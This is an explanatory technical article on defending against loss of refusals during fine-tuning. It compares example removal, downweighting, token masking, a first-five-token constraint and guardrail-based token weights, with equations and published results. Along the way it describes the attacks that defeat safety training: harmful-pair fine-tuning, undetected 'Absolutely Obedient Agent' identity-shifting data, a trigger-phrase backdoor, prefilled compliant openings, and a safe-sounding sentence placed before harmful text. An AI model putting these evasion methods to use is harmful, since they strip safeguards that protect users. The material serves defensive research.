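# Reweighting or removing risky fine-tuning data: example weights, token weights and the preservation of refusals

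## How removal, downweighting and token masking change the training loss

Publicly released language models have usually had safety training, which teaches them to decline harmful requests. Many developers then train these models further on their own data to suit a house style or a special task. They commonly use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer supplies prompts with the responses the model should give, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make those responses more probable. SFT can make the model stop refusing harmful requests, even when the new data contain no harmful answers.

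To make fine-tuning data safer, a developer can score every example for risk and then delete the risky ones (hard removal), keep them with less influence (downweighting), or switch off the training signal on particular words inside them, such as an opening "Sure, here is" (token masking). All three methods set weights in the same loss function, so writing out that function shows much of how they differ.

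### Why refusals wear away

The effect is fast with deliberately harmful data. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two safety-trained models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, for five passes on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They then gave each model 330 other harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 80.0% for Llama and from 1.8% to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten examples, for under $0.20, raised its share to 88.8%. Training on such data rewards complying with harmful requests, and the models also comply with harmful requests that were not in the data.

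The damage from ordinary data is harder to explain. The same team trained both models for one pass on Alpaca, a widely used collection of general instructions and answers. The share of responses given the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, also causes a substantial loss of safety, though a smaller one than training on harmful data.

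Fine-tuning on ordinary data can also greatly weaken refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested safety-trained models that gave harmful answers to almost none of the test requests before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, they gave harmful answers to up to 85.7%. Guo, Chen and colleagues argue that safety training mostly teaches the late layers to route an internal representation of harm towards a refusal, and that fine-tuning disturbs this routing but leaves the representation intact. They found that the refusal signal still rose through the later layers of the fine-tuned model, but the signal for complying rose higher. Adding a fixed refusal-style opening, without changing any parameters, cut harmful answers by 50%. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that take speech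 as input, where fine-tuning suppressed refusal but left the detection of harm intact.

Researchers disagree about which ordinary examples weaken safety, and this matters for every method that scores examples. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), He and colleagues showed in 2024 that benign examples degrade safety in fine-tuning when they resemble harmful data in the model's representations or gradients. If so, developers could identify the examples responsible. But Guo and colleagues compared random subsets of benign data with subsets from the top and bottom of a gradient-based ranking, and all of them damaged safety to a similar degree. If nearly any 100 ordinary examples can do this, ranking them is of little use, and removing or downweighting the highest-ranked ones cannot fully solve the problem.

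### One loss, three settings

A language model produces a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For example $i$, with prompt $x_i$ and response tokens $y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,T_i}$, the loss on token $t$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that token, after the prompt and the earlier response tokens:

$$\ell_{i,t}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$$

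Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities it assigns. SFT minimises the sum of these terms over the response tokens, which is how Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, write the objective. The general form puts a weight in front of every term:

$$\mathcal{L}_w(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} w_{i,t}\, \ell_{i,t}(\theta)$$

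$Z$ is a normalising constant, which matters more than it seems to and gets its own discussion below.

Ordinary SFT sets every $w_{i,t}$ to 1. Hard removal sets $w_{i,t}=0$ for all tokens of a flagged example. Downweighting gives all tokens of the example the same weight, between 0 and 1. Token masking sets the weight to 0 on chosen tokens and leaves it at 1 on the others. A developer can also give each token its own fractional weight, as some of the methods in later sections do.

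Removing an example is the same as giving it a weight of zero or masking every token in its response. A comparison of partial weighting with removal therefore has to use the same risk scores for both. If the weighted run also identifies risky material better, its advantage may come from that rather than from the weights.

### A batch with numbers

For example, a batch might contain one benign response and one flagged response. The benign response has 20 tokens, each with a loss of 1. The flagged response has 10 tokens. The first 3 express agreement and have a loss of 4 each, because the aligned model tends to refuse and so gives them a low probability. The other 7 have a loss of 1 each.

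| Treatment | Benign response | Flagged opening | Flagged remainder | Total | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 20 | 12 | 7 | 39 | 49% |
| Removed | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| Weight 0.2 | 20 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 23.8 | 16% |
| Opening masked | 20 | 0 | 7 | 27 | 26% |

Without any change, the flagged response supplies 19 of the 39 units of loss, although it holds only a third of the tokens. A weight of 0.2 reduces this to 3.8 of 23.8 units, while masking the opening words of agreement reduces it to 7 of 27. The mask leaves more flagged loss in total, but none of it comes from the words of agreement. Under the weight of 0.2, those words still supply 2.4 units, the same 63% of the flagged loss as before. Which method is safer depends on whether the danger lies in learning to agree or in learning the content that follows, so it can't be judged from the total loss alone.

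Loss is also only a rough proxy for the gradient, which is what changes the model. The gradient gives the direction and size of the parameter change that would lower the loss. A loss of 4 corresponds to a probability of about 0.018, and a loss of 1 to about 0.37. At the model's output, the gradient on the correct token's raw score has size one minus that probability, or 0.98 and 0.63 respectively, so a four-to-one ratio in loss becomes about 1.6 to one. If we add up these sizes and ignore direction, the untouched flagged response contributes 37% of the batch total, compared with 49% of the loss. The comparison is even rougher inside the network, where gradients from different tokens can reinforce or cancel each other. Loss is still a useful guide to where gradients are large here, since Qi and colleagues measured both while fine-tuning on harmful examples and found both largest on the first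 few tokens.

### What a masked token still does

The model still reads a masked token and is still trained to predict later tokens in the response with the masked one as context. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses this property in a pretraining method. The method sets the loss on risky tokens to zero but keeps them visible to the attention mechanism, the part of the network through which later positions draw on earlier ones. The internal state at a risky token is then trained only through its effect on predicting safer tokens later in the text.

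*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) inserts an invented marker word throughout a training corpus and masks the loss wherever that word is the target. The model learns to condition on the marker without learning to write it. An otherwise identical run without the mask produced a markedly less safe model after later fine-tuning on risky advice, but why the mask matters so much "remains poorly understood".

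In the batch above, masking the opening leaves no term in the loss that directly raises the probability of agreeing to the request. The 7 later tokens still raise the probability of the harmful content given an opening that agrees. Some interfaces let users write the first words of the model's answer, so a user could supply that opening, and the model would then be more likely to continue with the harmful content. Masking the whole response or removing the example avoids this. Cutting the opening out of the text would be worse than masking it, because the harmful content would then directly follow the request, and training would teach the model to produce it without agreeing first.

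### Dividing by tokens or by weights

$Z$ divides every term equally, so the shares in the table stay the same. But $Z$ changes the size of the loss, and therefore the size of the training step.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, mask risky tokens and divide the summed loss by the number of all response tokens, including masked ones. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, select useful tokens during pretraining and divide by the number selected, which equals the sum of the weights when weights are 0 or 1. With the opening masked in the example batch, dividing by all 30 tokens gives a loss of 0.9, and dividing by the 27 unmasked tokens gives 1.0. The gap widens as more tokens are masked. If the whole flagged response is masked but stays in the batch, each benign token's loss is multiplied by 1/30 under the first rule and 1/20 under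 the second.

Dividing by all tokens therefore acts a little like lowering the learning rate, which by itself protects refusals, judging by the Alpaca runs of 2023. Removal usually deletes the example before batching, so its tokens never enter the count. A comparison between removal and masking can therefore unintentionally include a difference in step size. AdamW, the optimiser in the 2023 Llama experiments, limits this effect because it rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients. This mostly cancels a constant factor, but not one that varies from batch to batch.

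Dividing by the sum of the weights can cancel the downweighting. Suppose a batch contains only the flagged response, at weight 0.2. The weighted loss is 3.8 and the weights sum to 2, so the result is 1.9, the same as the unweighted average of 19 over 10. This can realistically happen with small batches or when a user uploads only harmful data, so a developer who normalises by the weights within each batch could wrongly believe that downweighting is protecting the model.

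### When the risk score is wrong

All of these treatments depend on a risk score, which can rate harmful data as safe (a false negative) or flag useful data as risky (a false positive).

False negatives can be very common. Qi and colleagues ran three moderation tools over the 100 harmful answers from their 2023 attack. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 21%, Google's Perspective 17% and the open-source Detoxify 27%, while their GPT-4 judge flagged all 100. They also wrote ten conversations with no harmful content, in which the model takes on the name "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and opens its answers to harmless tasks with a promise to obey. Neither the three tools nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of these, yet training GPT-3.5 Turbo on them raised the share of its answers that received the worst grade from 0% to 87.3%.

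*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) shows that how well removal works depends on how many harmful examples the detector misses. The experiment used a guardrail model (a separate classifier that judges whether a prompt and response are safe) to filter a wholly harmful dataset, then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the examples that were not flagged. The fine-tuned model answered 79.23% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench test set safely with a guardrail that missed 3% of the examples, and 56.35% with one that missed 18%. The original model scored 90.19%, and fine-tuning without any filter gave 3.27%. This is a harsh setting, because all the data left after filtering are harmful and no benign data dilute them.

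False positives reduce task performance. This is Li and colleagues' main argument against removing whole examples, since a flagged response may contain many tokens that teach the task. Coarse masking has the same problem. When Li and colleagues masked the first five tokens of every response, safety improved but task performance fell, because the openings of benign answers also carry information. False positives do more harm when the treatment is harsher. Wang and colleagues masked both possibly and definitely toxic tokens, but when they tried penalizing the probability of risky tokens, they limited the penalty to definitely toxic ones because the wider version slightly degraded the model.

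Graded weights reduce the effect of these errors when scores are near the cut-off, but do little when the classifier is confidently wrong. Let the score $s$ run from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). A cut-off at 0.5 gives weight 1 to examples below it and 0 to those above it, while a simple graded rule gives each example weight $1-s$. A harmful example with a score of 0.4 gets a weight of 1 under the cut-off and 0.6 under the graded rule. A useful example with a score of 0.6 is removed under the cut-off but keeps a weight of 0.4 under the graded rule. A harmful example that the classifier confidently scores at 0.02 gets a weight of 0.98 under the graded rule, which is almost no protection.

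Downweighting also lets in more harmful signal than removal when the classifier has flagged examples correctly. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 harmful examples and the classifier misses 3% of them. Removing the flagged examples leaves 30 harmful ones at full weight. Keeping the 970 flagged examples at a weight of 0.1 adds the equivalent of 97 more, for a total of 127, or about four times as much harmful signal. This is worthwhile only if enough of the data the classifier flags in practice is useful. The case for partial weights is therefore weaker when the classifier is good or the flagged data contains little of value.

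### How the experiments measure safety and task performance

The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. For a test set $\mathcal{H}$,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{100}{|\mathcal{H}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbf{1}[\text{the judge finds the answer to } x \text{ harmful}]$$

A lower harmfulness rate means a safer model. The judge is normally another language model. The most common test set is HEx-PHI, the 330 instructions from the 2023 study. Some papers instead report a safety score, the percentage of answers that the judge rates safe, so higher is better. The two measures add up to 100 if they use the same judge and threshold. They often don't add up to 100 across studies, because the 2023 experiments counted an answer as harmful only if it got the worst of five grades, while *Shape it Up!* asked GPT-4o whether an answer was safe.

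Safety scores should be read alongside task performance, because a model that has stopped working can still score well on safety. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* reports one comparison in which Vaccine, a defence that uses adversarial training before fine-tuning, scored 91.92% for safety on AdvBench but answered only 0.09% of questions correctly on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. Studies mostly measure task performance by accuracy on GSM8K for mathematics or MMLU for general knowledge.

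Win rate measures how a model compares with an opponent. A judge sees both models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the win rate is the percentage of prompts on which it picks the model under test. Li and colleagues use win rate for safety and for most of their task results. Their opponent is a model trained with standard SFT on the full dataset, and they fix its score at 50. The win rate therefore depends on how bad that opponent is. Suppose the standard SFT model answers 95 of 100 harmful requests, and a defended model answers 80, refusing the same 5 and 15 more. If the defended model wins on those 15 and the judge splits the other 85 evenly, its win rate is 57.5, which is above the opponent's 50 even though its ASR is still 80%.

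Win rates and safety scores can give very different impressions of the same method. SEAL, which learns to rank whole examples and discards the lowest-ranked, has a win rate of 68.83 on HEx-PHI in the experiments of Li and colleagues. *Shape it Up!* reports a safety score of 13.03% for SEAL on the same test set. These figures do not contradict each other, because the experiments differ in the model (Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the first, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in the second), the training data and the share of examples discarded. But a reader who saw only the win rate would probably take SEAL for a working defence, even though a win rate does not measure how many harmful requests the model still answers.

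## A fixed constraint on the first five tokens

A developer can also choose which tokens to downweight by position alone, without a classifier. Qi and colleagues (2024) did this with a loss that restrains learning on the first five tokens of every response, harmful or benign, and leaves later tokens almost unrestrained. They chose the opening tokens because they found that fine-tuning changes the model most there and that refusals depend heavily on them.

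### Where fine-tuning changes the model

Llama-2-7B-Chat begins 96.1% of its answers to the harmful HEx-PHI instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully. When Qi and colleagues forced its answers to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. When they gave the chat model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and supplying forty tokens raised this only to 57.0%. They conclude that safety training had mainly changed how responses begin, which they call "shallow safety alignment".

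Fine-tuning on harmful data undoes the change within a few updates. The team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 harmful pairs from the 2023 attack, in batches of 64. The ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. They also used KL divergence to measure how far the model's next-token probabilities were from the aligned model's at each token position. The divergence, the loss and the gradient were all largest on the first few tokens.

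The team also fine-tuned the same model on two benign datasets: Samsum, which pairs chat conversations with summaries, and SQL Create Context, which pairs questions with database queries. The gradients were again largest on the first tokens. Qi and colleagues explain that the aligned model assigns high probability to opening a harmless answer with something like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the task data start directly with the summary or query. They suggest that the large corrections to these openings also disturb the refusals that occupy the same positions. Most of the damage came early. After ten updates the ASR was 22.1% on Samsum and 13.6% on SQL Create Context, and after more than 600 updates it was only 25.5% and 14.9%. But the timing would be the same if the first updates were too large, whichever tokens they came from, and a later experiment by the same team supports this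 simpler explanation for benign data.

### The objective and its changing weight

For each response token, the constrained objective compares the fine-tuned model's probability with the aligned model's. Let

$$\Delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$\Delta_t$ is zero when the two models agree on the training token, and negative once fine-tuning has made that token more probable. The loss for one response is

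$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log\left(1 + e^{\beta_t \Delta_t}\right)$$

where $\beta_t$ is a positive number that the developer sets for each position. A larger $\beta_t$ means a tighter constraint.

The gradient shows that this loss is a form of token weighting. The derivative of $\log(1+e^z)$ is the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at $z=0$. By the chain rule, the gradient of one term is $\frac{2}{\beta_t} \cdot \sigma(\beta_t\Delta_t) \cdot \beta_t \nabla\Delta_t$. The two factors of $\beta_t$ cancel. Since the aligned model is fixed, $\nabla\Delta_t$ is just $-\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the gradient of the ordinary loss $\ell_t$. So

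$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t \nabla \ell_t, \qquad w_t = 2\sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t)$$

At the start of fine-tuning the two models are identical, so $\Delta_t = 0$, $\sigma(0) = 1/2$ and every weight is 1. The first update is therefore the same as in standard SFT. As the training token becomes more probable, $\Delta_t$ falls below zero and the weight shrinks. If the token becomes less probable than it was under the aligned model, the weight rises above 1, up to a limit of 2. These are the weights for the three values of $\beta_t$ that the team used:

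| $\Delta_t$ | Token's probability compared with the aligned model | Weight at $\beta_t=0.1$ | Weight at $\beta_t=0.5$ | Weight at $\beta_t=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.37 times | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.76 |
| 0 | Same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 2.7 times | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| −2 | 7.4 times | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| −4 | 55 times | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.0007 |

The weight depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it slows learning most for tokens to which the aligned model gives a low probability. Suppose the aligned model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001 as the first token of its answer to a harmful request. At $\beta_t=2$, a sevenfold rise brings "Sure" to only 0.007 but cuts its weight to about 0.04, so further learning from that token is very slow. A token that starts at 0.4 can rise by a factor of at most 2.5, so its weight stays above 0.27. The formula doesn't measure harm, so it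 constrains an unusual benign opening, such as a bare line of arithmetic, in the same way as "Sure".

The weight is also always positive, so a training token's own gradient always pushes its probability up, though more weakly as the model drifts. A KL penalty's gradient, by contrast, can pull the probabilities back towards the aligned model. Qi and colleagues derive their objective from a reinforcement-learning problem with a KL penalty at each position, where $\beta_t$ sets the penalty's strength, but the optimiser applies it as a set of token weights that change during training. The method therefore belongs with downweighting, although it needs the aligned model to compute its weights.

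The June 2024 version of the paper sets $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Qi and colleagues published the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, which later re-ran the method, gives the first value as 0.2. When the first token has become 7.4 times more probable, its weight is 0.54 if $\beta_t$ is 0.5 and 0.80 if it is 0.2, so the re-runs may have restrained the first token less than the original experiments did.

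### Results on attacks and ordinary tasks

Qi and colleagues tested the objective on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT against three attacks. The first used the 100 harmful pairs. The second, identity shifting, used an enlarged set of 100 conversations in the style of the "Absolutely Obedient Agent" data. The third planted a backdoor by training the model on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and 100 that contained a secret phrase and were paired with harmful answers, so that it would misbehave only when a user included the phrase. The team also trained on three benign tasks, scoring Samsum and SQL Create Context by ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and GSM8K by accuracy. All figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

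| Training data and measure | Llama-2: aligned | Llama-2: standard SFT | Llama-2: constrained | Gemma: aligned | Gemma: standard SFT | Gemma: constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful pairs, ASR | 1.5 | 88.9 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Identity shifting, ASR | 0 | 79.5 | 8.1 | 0 | 83.6 | 9.1 |
| Backdoor, no phrase, ASR | 1.5 | 7.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Backdoor, with phrase, ASR | 1.7 | 90.9 | 10.9 | 1.8 | 82.3 | 1.9 |
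| Samsum, ASR | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Samsum, ROUGE-1 | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 | 36.0 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| SQL, ASR | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| SQL, ROUGE-1 | 14.9 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 88.0 | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| GSM8K, ASR | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 | 28.5 | 63.3 | 63.6 |

The constraint strongly protects both models against the attacks. The identity-shifting result is especially useful because filtering with moderation tools would have removed none of the original ten conversations. The constraint doesn't require examples to be flagged, and it is tightest at the start of the response, where the promise to obey appears.

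The results from benign fine-tuning are weaker evidence. Gemma lost almost no safety under standard SFT, so the constraint had little to prevent. On Llama-2, GSM8K accuracy rose by 11.9 points with the constraint and by 16.2 without it, so the constraint removed about a quarter of the gain.

### How much comes from the warm-up

The constrained runs in that table had a second advantage. Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, a practice called warm-up, and they did this only for the constrained runs. They had a good reason. Every weight starts at 1 and falls only after the model has already drifted, so a few full-sized early updates could break the refusals before the constraint took effect. But warm-up can protect refusals by itself, so the comparison with standard SFT mixes two changes. The team separated them in a further experiment on Llama-2, with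 these ASRs:

| Training data | Standard SFT | Standard SFT with warm-up | Constrained | Constrained with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful pairs | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Identity shifting | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |
| Backdoor, with phrase | 90.9 | 80.5 | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| Samsum | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| SQL | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| GSM8K | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

On the harmful pairs, warm-up alone had no effect, and the constraint provided most of the protection. Protection against identity shifting required both. On the three benign tasks, warm-up alone brought standard SFT to within one percentage point of the constrained runs, a difference of at most three of the 330 test instructions. Standard SFT with warm-up also scored 41.6% on GSM8K, against 37.4% for the constrained run. A developer fine-tuning Llama-2 on clean task data would therefore have gained almost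 no protection from the constraint and lost about four points of GSM8K accuracy.

This also weakens the token-based explanation of why benign data damages refusals. If smaller early updates prevent nearly all of the damage, the size of those updates matters at least as much as the position of the tokens that produce them. The two explanations are compatible, since the opening tokens have the largest gradients early in fine-tuning.

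### Tight, loose and uniform constraints

Qi and colleagues also tested whether the position of the constraint matters, by giving every token in the response the same $\beta$. These are their results on Llama-2:

| Training data and measure | 0.5, then 2, then 0.1 | 0.1 throughout | 0.5 throughout | 2 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful pairs, ASR | 4.6 | 86.2 | 7.2 | 0.5 |
| Identity shifting, ASR | 8.1 | 41.6 | 17.1 | 3.4 |
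| Backdoor, with phrase, ASR | 10.9 | 74.4 | 24.3 | 1.4 |
| Samsum, ROUGE-1 | 50.1 | 51.7 | 49.8 | 42.5 |
| SQL, ROUGE-1 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 92.6 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 37.4 | 39.4 | 34.8 | 2.1 |

The loose constraint barely protects against the harmful pairs. The tight one is the safest, but GSM8K accuracy falls to 2.1%, far below the 25.5% the model scored before fine-tuning, so the training must have damaged an ability the model already had. The schedule by position avoids both failures.

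The schedule's advantage over a uniform 0.5 is smaller. The uniform setting reduced the ASR on harmful pairs to 7.2%, and its GSM8K accuracy was 2.6 points lower than the schedule's. So most of the protection against harmful pairs comes from constraining tokens that drift, regardless of their position. Concentrating the constraint on the first five tokens helps more against identity shifting and the backdoor, where it cuts the remaining ASR by at least half. The team varied the strength of the constraint but kept the boundary at five tokens, so these experiments don't show whether three or ten would work better.

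They also tried to make the refusals themselves less dependent on the opening. They further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful instructions with refusals, and in half of the cases they placed between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They mixed in harmless instructions with the model's own original answers to preserve its usual behaviour. The resulting model continued from a five-token harmful opening in 2.8% of cases, down from 42.1%. Standard SFT on Samsum then led to an ASR of 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original model. But standard SFT on the 100 harmful pairs raised the ASR to 55.2%. Adding the constraint and warm-up reduced this to 5.2%, about the same as when the original model was fine-tuned this way. The constraint was therefore still needed under attack, even with deeper refusals.

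### Re-runs on a smaller model

*Shape it Up!* compares the objective, which it calls Deep Token, with its own method, which sets token weights from a guardrail model's scores. Most of these tests use Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Unlike the original experiments, they also compare the constraint with hard removal on the same data, using a guardrail model with a 3% miss rate on the harmful data to flag examples for removal. The table gives safety scores on HEx-PHI, where the original model scores 75.45%, and GSM8K accuracy where the data included mathematics.

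| Training data | Safety: standard SFT | Safety: removal | Safety: constrained | GSM8K: standard SFT | GSM8K: removal | GSM8K: constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only | 4.85 | 56.36 | 35.76 | – | – | – |
| Harmful plus trusted safe data | 46.36 | 91.52 | 83.94 | – | – | – |
| GSM8K with 5% harmful | 5.15 | 41.82 | 3.03 | 32.98 | 34.65 | 12.36 |
| GSM8K, harmful and safe data, 9:1:1 | 73.94 | 83.33 | 44.55 | 34.95 | 35.56 | 7.96 |

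Removal was safer than the constraint in all four settings. The constraint still improved safety considerably when there were no mathematics data. Once GSM8K made up most of the training set, the constrained model was less safe than the standard SFT model and much worse at the task. In the last setting its accuracy was 7.96%, while standard SFT, removal and two other defences all scored between 34% and 36%. Two further defences lost less accuracy than the constraint, scoring 28.28% and 16.68%.

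*Shape it Up!* attributes the low accuracy to the heavy restraint on the first few tokens, which hinders learning. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model also lost general knowledge. Its MMLU score was 36.71% in the last setting, compared with 45.56% for standard SFT on the same data. After training on harmful data alone, the constrained model's score had stayed at 46.52%. Mathematics training under a tight constraint seems to have damaged existing abilities, as in the original run with a $\beta$ of 2 throughout.

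The loss of safety is harder to explain. The constraint may reduce only the gradient from the opening tokens. Later tokens keep nearly their full weight and change the same parameters, so long training on them could shift the opening indirectly. None of these experiments tests this explanation.

Results on Llama-2-7B-Chat were much better. After training on harmful data only, the constrained model scored 86.67% for safety on HEx-PHI and 95.38% on AdvBench, while the aligned model scored 97.27% and 99.81%. *Shape it Up!* takes this as evidence that the method needs careful tuning of $\beta_t$ for each model, and notes that Qi and colleagues give no procedure for this. This is plausible, but the re-runs do not include a search for a better schedule on the 1B model, so it is unknown whether a well-tuned schedule would match removal there. The two models also differ in size and in safety training,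 either of which could explain the gap. The results suggest that a schedule chosen for 7B models does not transfer reliably.

Harmful text after the fifth token defeats the constraint more directly. In another test, *Shape it Up!* put a safe-sounding sentence in front of every harmful response in the training data. The constrained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct then scored 5.76% for safety on HEx-PHI and 0.96% on AdvBench, about as badly as standard SFT, which scored 4.55% and 3.65%. In the paper's printed example, the model says it cannot assist and then gives the harmful instructions. The aligned model already assigns high probability to refusal words at the start, so the constraint has little effect there. The harmful content comes later, where $\beta_t$ is 0.1, and a token there keeps 90% of its weight even after becoming seven times more probable.

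### Position as a measure of risk

Li and colleagues used a blunter version of the same idea, a five-token mask, which improved safety but hurt performance on SlimOrca, a general instruction-following test. The mask blocks learning from the opening tokens from the first update, whereas the constraint lets the model learn a little from them and takes effect only after some drift. Their main comparison does not include the constrained objective as a baseline, so it is unclear how much of the decline on SlimOrca a gradual weight would have avoided.

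They had chosen five tokens after measuring where fine-tuning shifts the model towards unsafe behaviour. For this they trained a deliberately unsafe copy of the aligned model on harmful data. At each token of the fine-tuning set, they computed the fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the aligned model and subtracted its divergence from the unsafe copy:

$$\Delta\mathrm{KL} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\text{aligned}} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\text{unsafe}}$$

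A rising value means the fine-tuned model is moving away from the aligned model and towards the unsafe one. The largest shifts came in the first few tokens, where compliant openings replaced refusals. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' measurements, although the two teams used different data and a different comparison. But Li and colleagues also found large shifts in the middle and towards the end of responses, including at the seventh token. Some of these tokens named something harmful, such as "crime", while others looked innocuous. A constraint that ends at a fixed position would have to cover most of the response to catch them all, and the uniform constraint of 2 shows that such broad coverage can hurt performance on the task. Li and colleagues' method, TOSS, therefore scores each token with two reference models.

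Token position, used as a risk score, has high rates of both false positives and false negatives. It flags the opening of every benign response and misses any harm that starts later. The false positives hurt performance more on some tasks than others. On Llama-2, the constraint lowered scores by 0.6 points on SQL Create Context and 4.3 points on GSM8K. An attacker can easily cause false negatives by adding one sentence before the harmful text, which moves it past the first five tokens.

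A classifier tends to make different mistakes from the constraint. Moderation tools missed the identity-shifting conversations, where the problem is the opening promise to obey, but the constraint handled such data well. A developer could remove the examples that a guardrail model flags and then constrain the opening tokens of the rest. *Shape it Up!* tests removal and the constraint only separately, so it does not show whether combining them would keep the benefits of both or whether the constraint would still ruin performance on mathematics.

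## Guardrail scores as token weights

A guardrail model can identify the tokens to restrain wherever they appear in a response. STAR-DSS, which Peng, Chen and colleagues presented in *Shape it Up!* at NeurIPS 2025, uses a guardrail's scores as token weights and adds a KL penalty where the scores are low. The name combines the score, Safety Trajectory Assessment of Response, with the training method, dynamic safety shaping. The team also tested hard removal with the same guardrail and data, and STAR-DSS was safer in all four settings and much safer in two. It is hard to tell how much of this advantage comes from the weights and how much from the penalty.

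### Scoring an unfinished response

A guardrail model such as Meta's Llama Guard outputs its verdict as text, "safe" or "unsafe". Like any language model, it first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Peng and colleagues take the logits $z$ of the two verdicts and convert the gap between them into a number from 0 to 1:

$$V = \sigma(z_{\text{safe}} - z_{\text{unsafe}})$$

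Here $\sigma$ is again the sigmoid function, so equal logits give a score of 0.5. If the "safe" logit is 3 higher, $V$ is 0.95, and if it is 3 lower, $V$ is 0.05. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes essentially the same calculation for complete responses, where the result serves as a reward in reinforcement learning.

STAR-DSS repeats the calculation on partial responses. The guardrail scores the prompt with the first five tokens of the response, then with the first ten, and so on. Each score applies to the newest chunk of five tokens. A token's weight can therefore reflect up to four tokens that come after it, but harm in a later chunk can't lower an earlier chunk's score.

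Peng and colleagues interpret $V$ as an estimate of how likely the response is to continue safely. This is generous, because $V$ is really the guardrail's confidence in its verdict on the text so far, and developers normally apply the guardrails they use to whole responses. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard model trained more directly to judge partial responses. Its training labels mark the token at which a response turns unsafe, and labels within 16 tokens of that point count three or five times as much as others, depending on the training phase. After that point, the labels stay unsafe until the end of the response, whereas a STAR score can rise again when the text becomes harmless. A developer could plausibly use such a guard's token scores as training weights.

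The team plotted average scores over two datasets. $V$ stayed near 0 throughout the responses in PureBad, a wholly harmful set from the 2023 fine-tuning study, and near 1 throughout those in GSM8K. The low scores at the start of PureBad responses are useful because they make STAR-DSS suppress the affirmative openings too. But for most examples in both datasets, the token weights hardly vary within a response, staying close to 0 if the example is harmful and close to 1 if it is benign, which is almost what hard removal does.

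### The loss for a response that turns harmful

Let $V_k$ be the score of chunk $k$ and $\ell_t$ the ordinary cross-entropy loss on token $t$. The loss for one response is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k \sum_{t \in \text{chunk } k} \Big[ V_k\, \ell_t + \lambda\,(1 - V_k)\, D_t \Big]$$

$D_t$ is the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities from the aligned model's, with both models given the same prompt and earlier tokens. The constant $\lambda$, which Peng and colleagues write as $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ and set to 0.5, controls the strength of the penalty.

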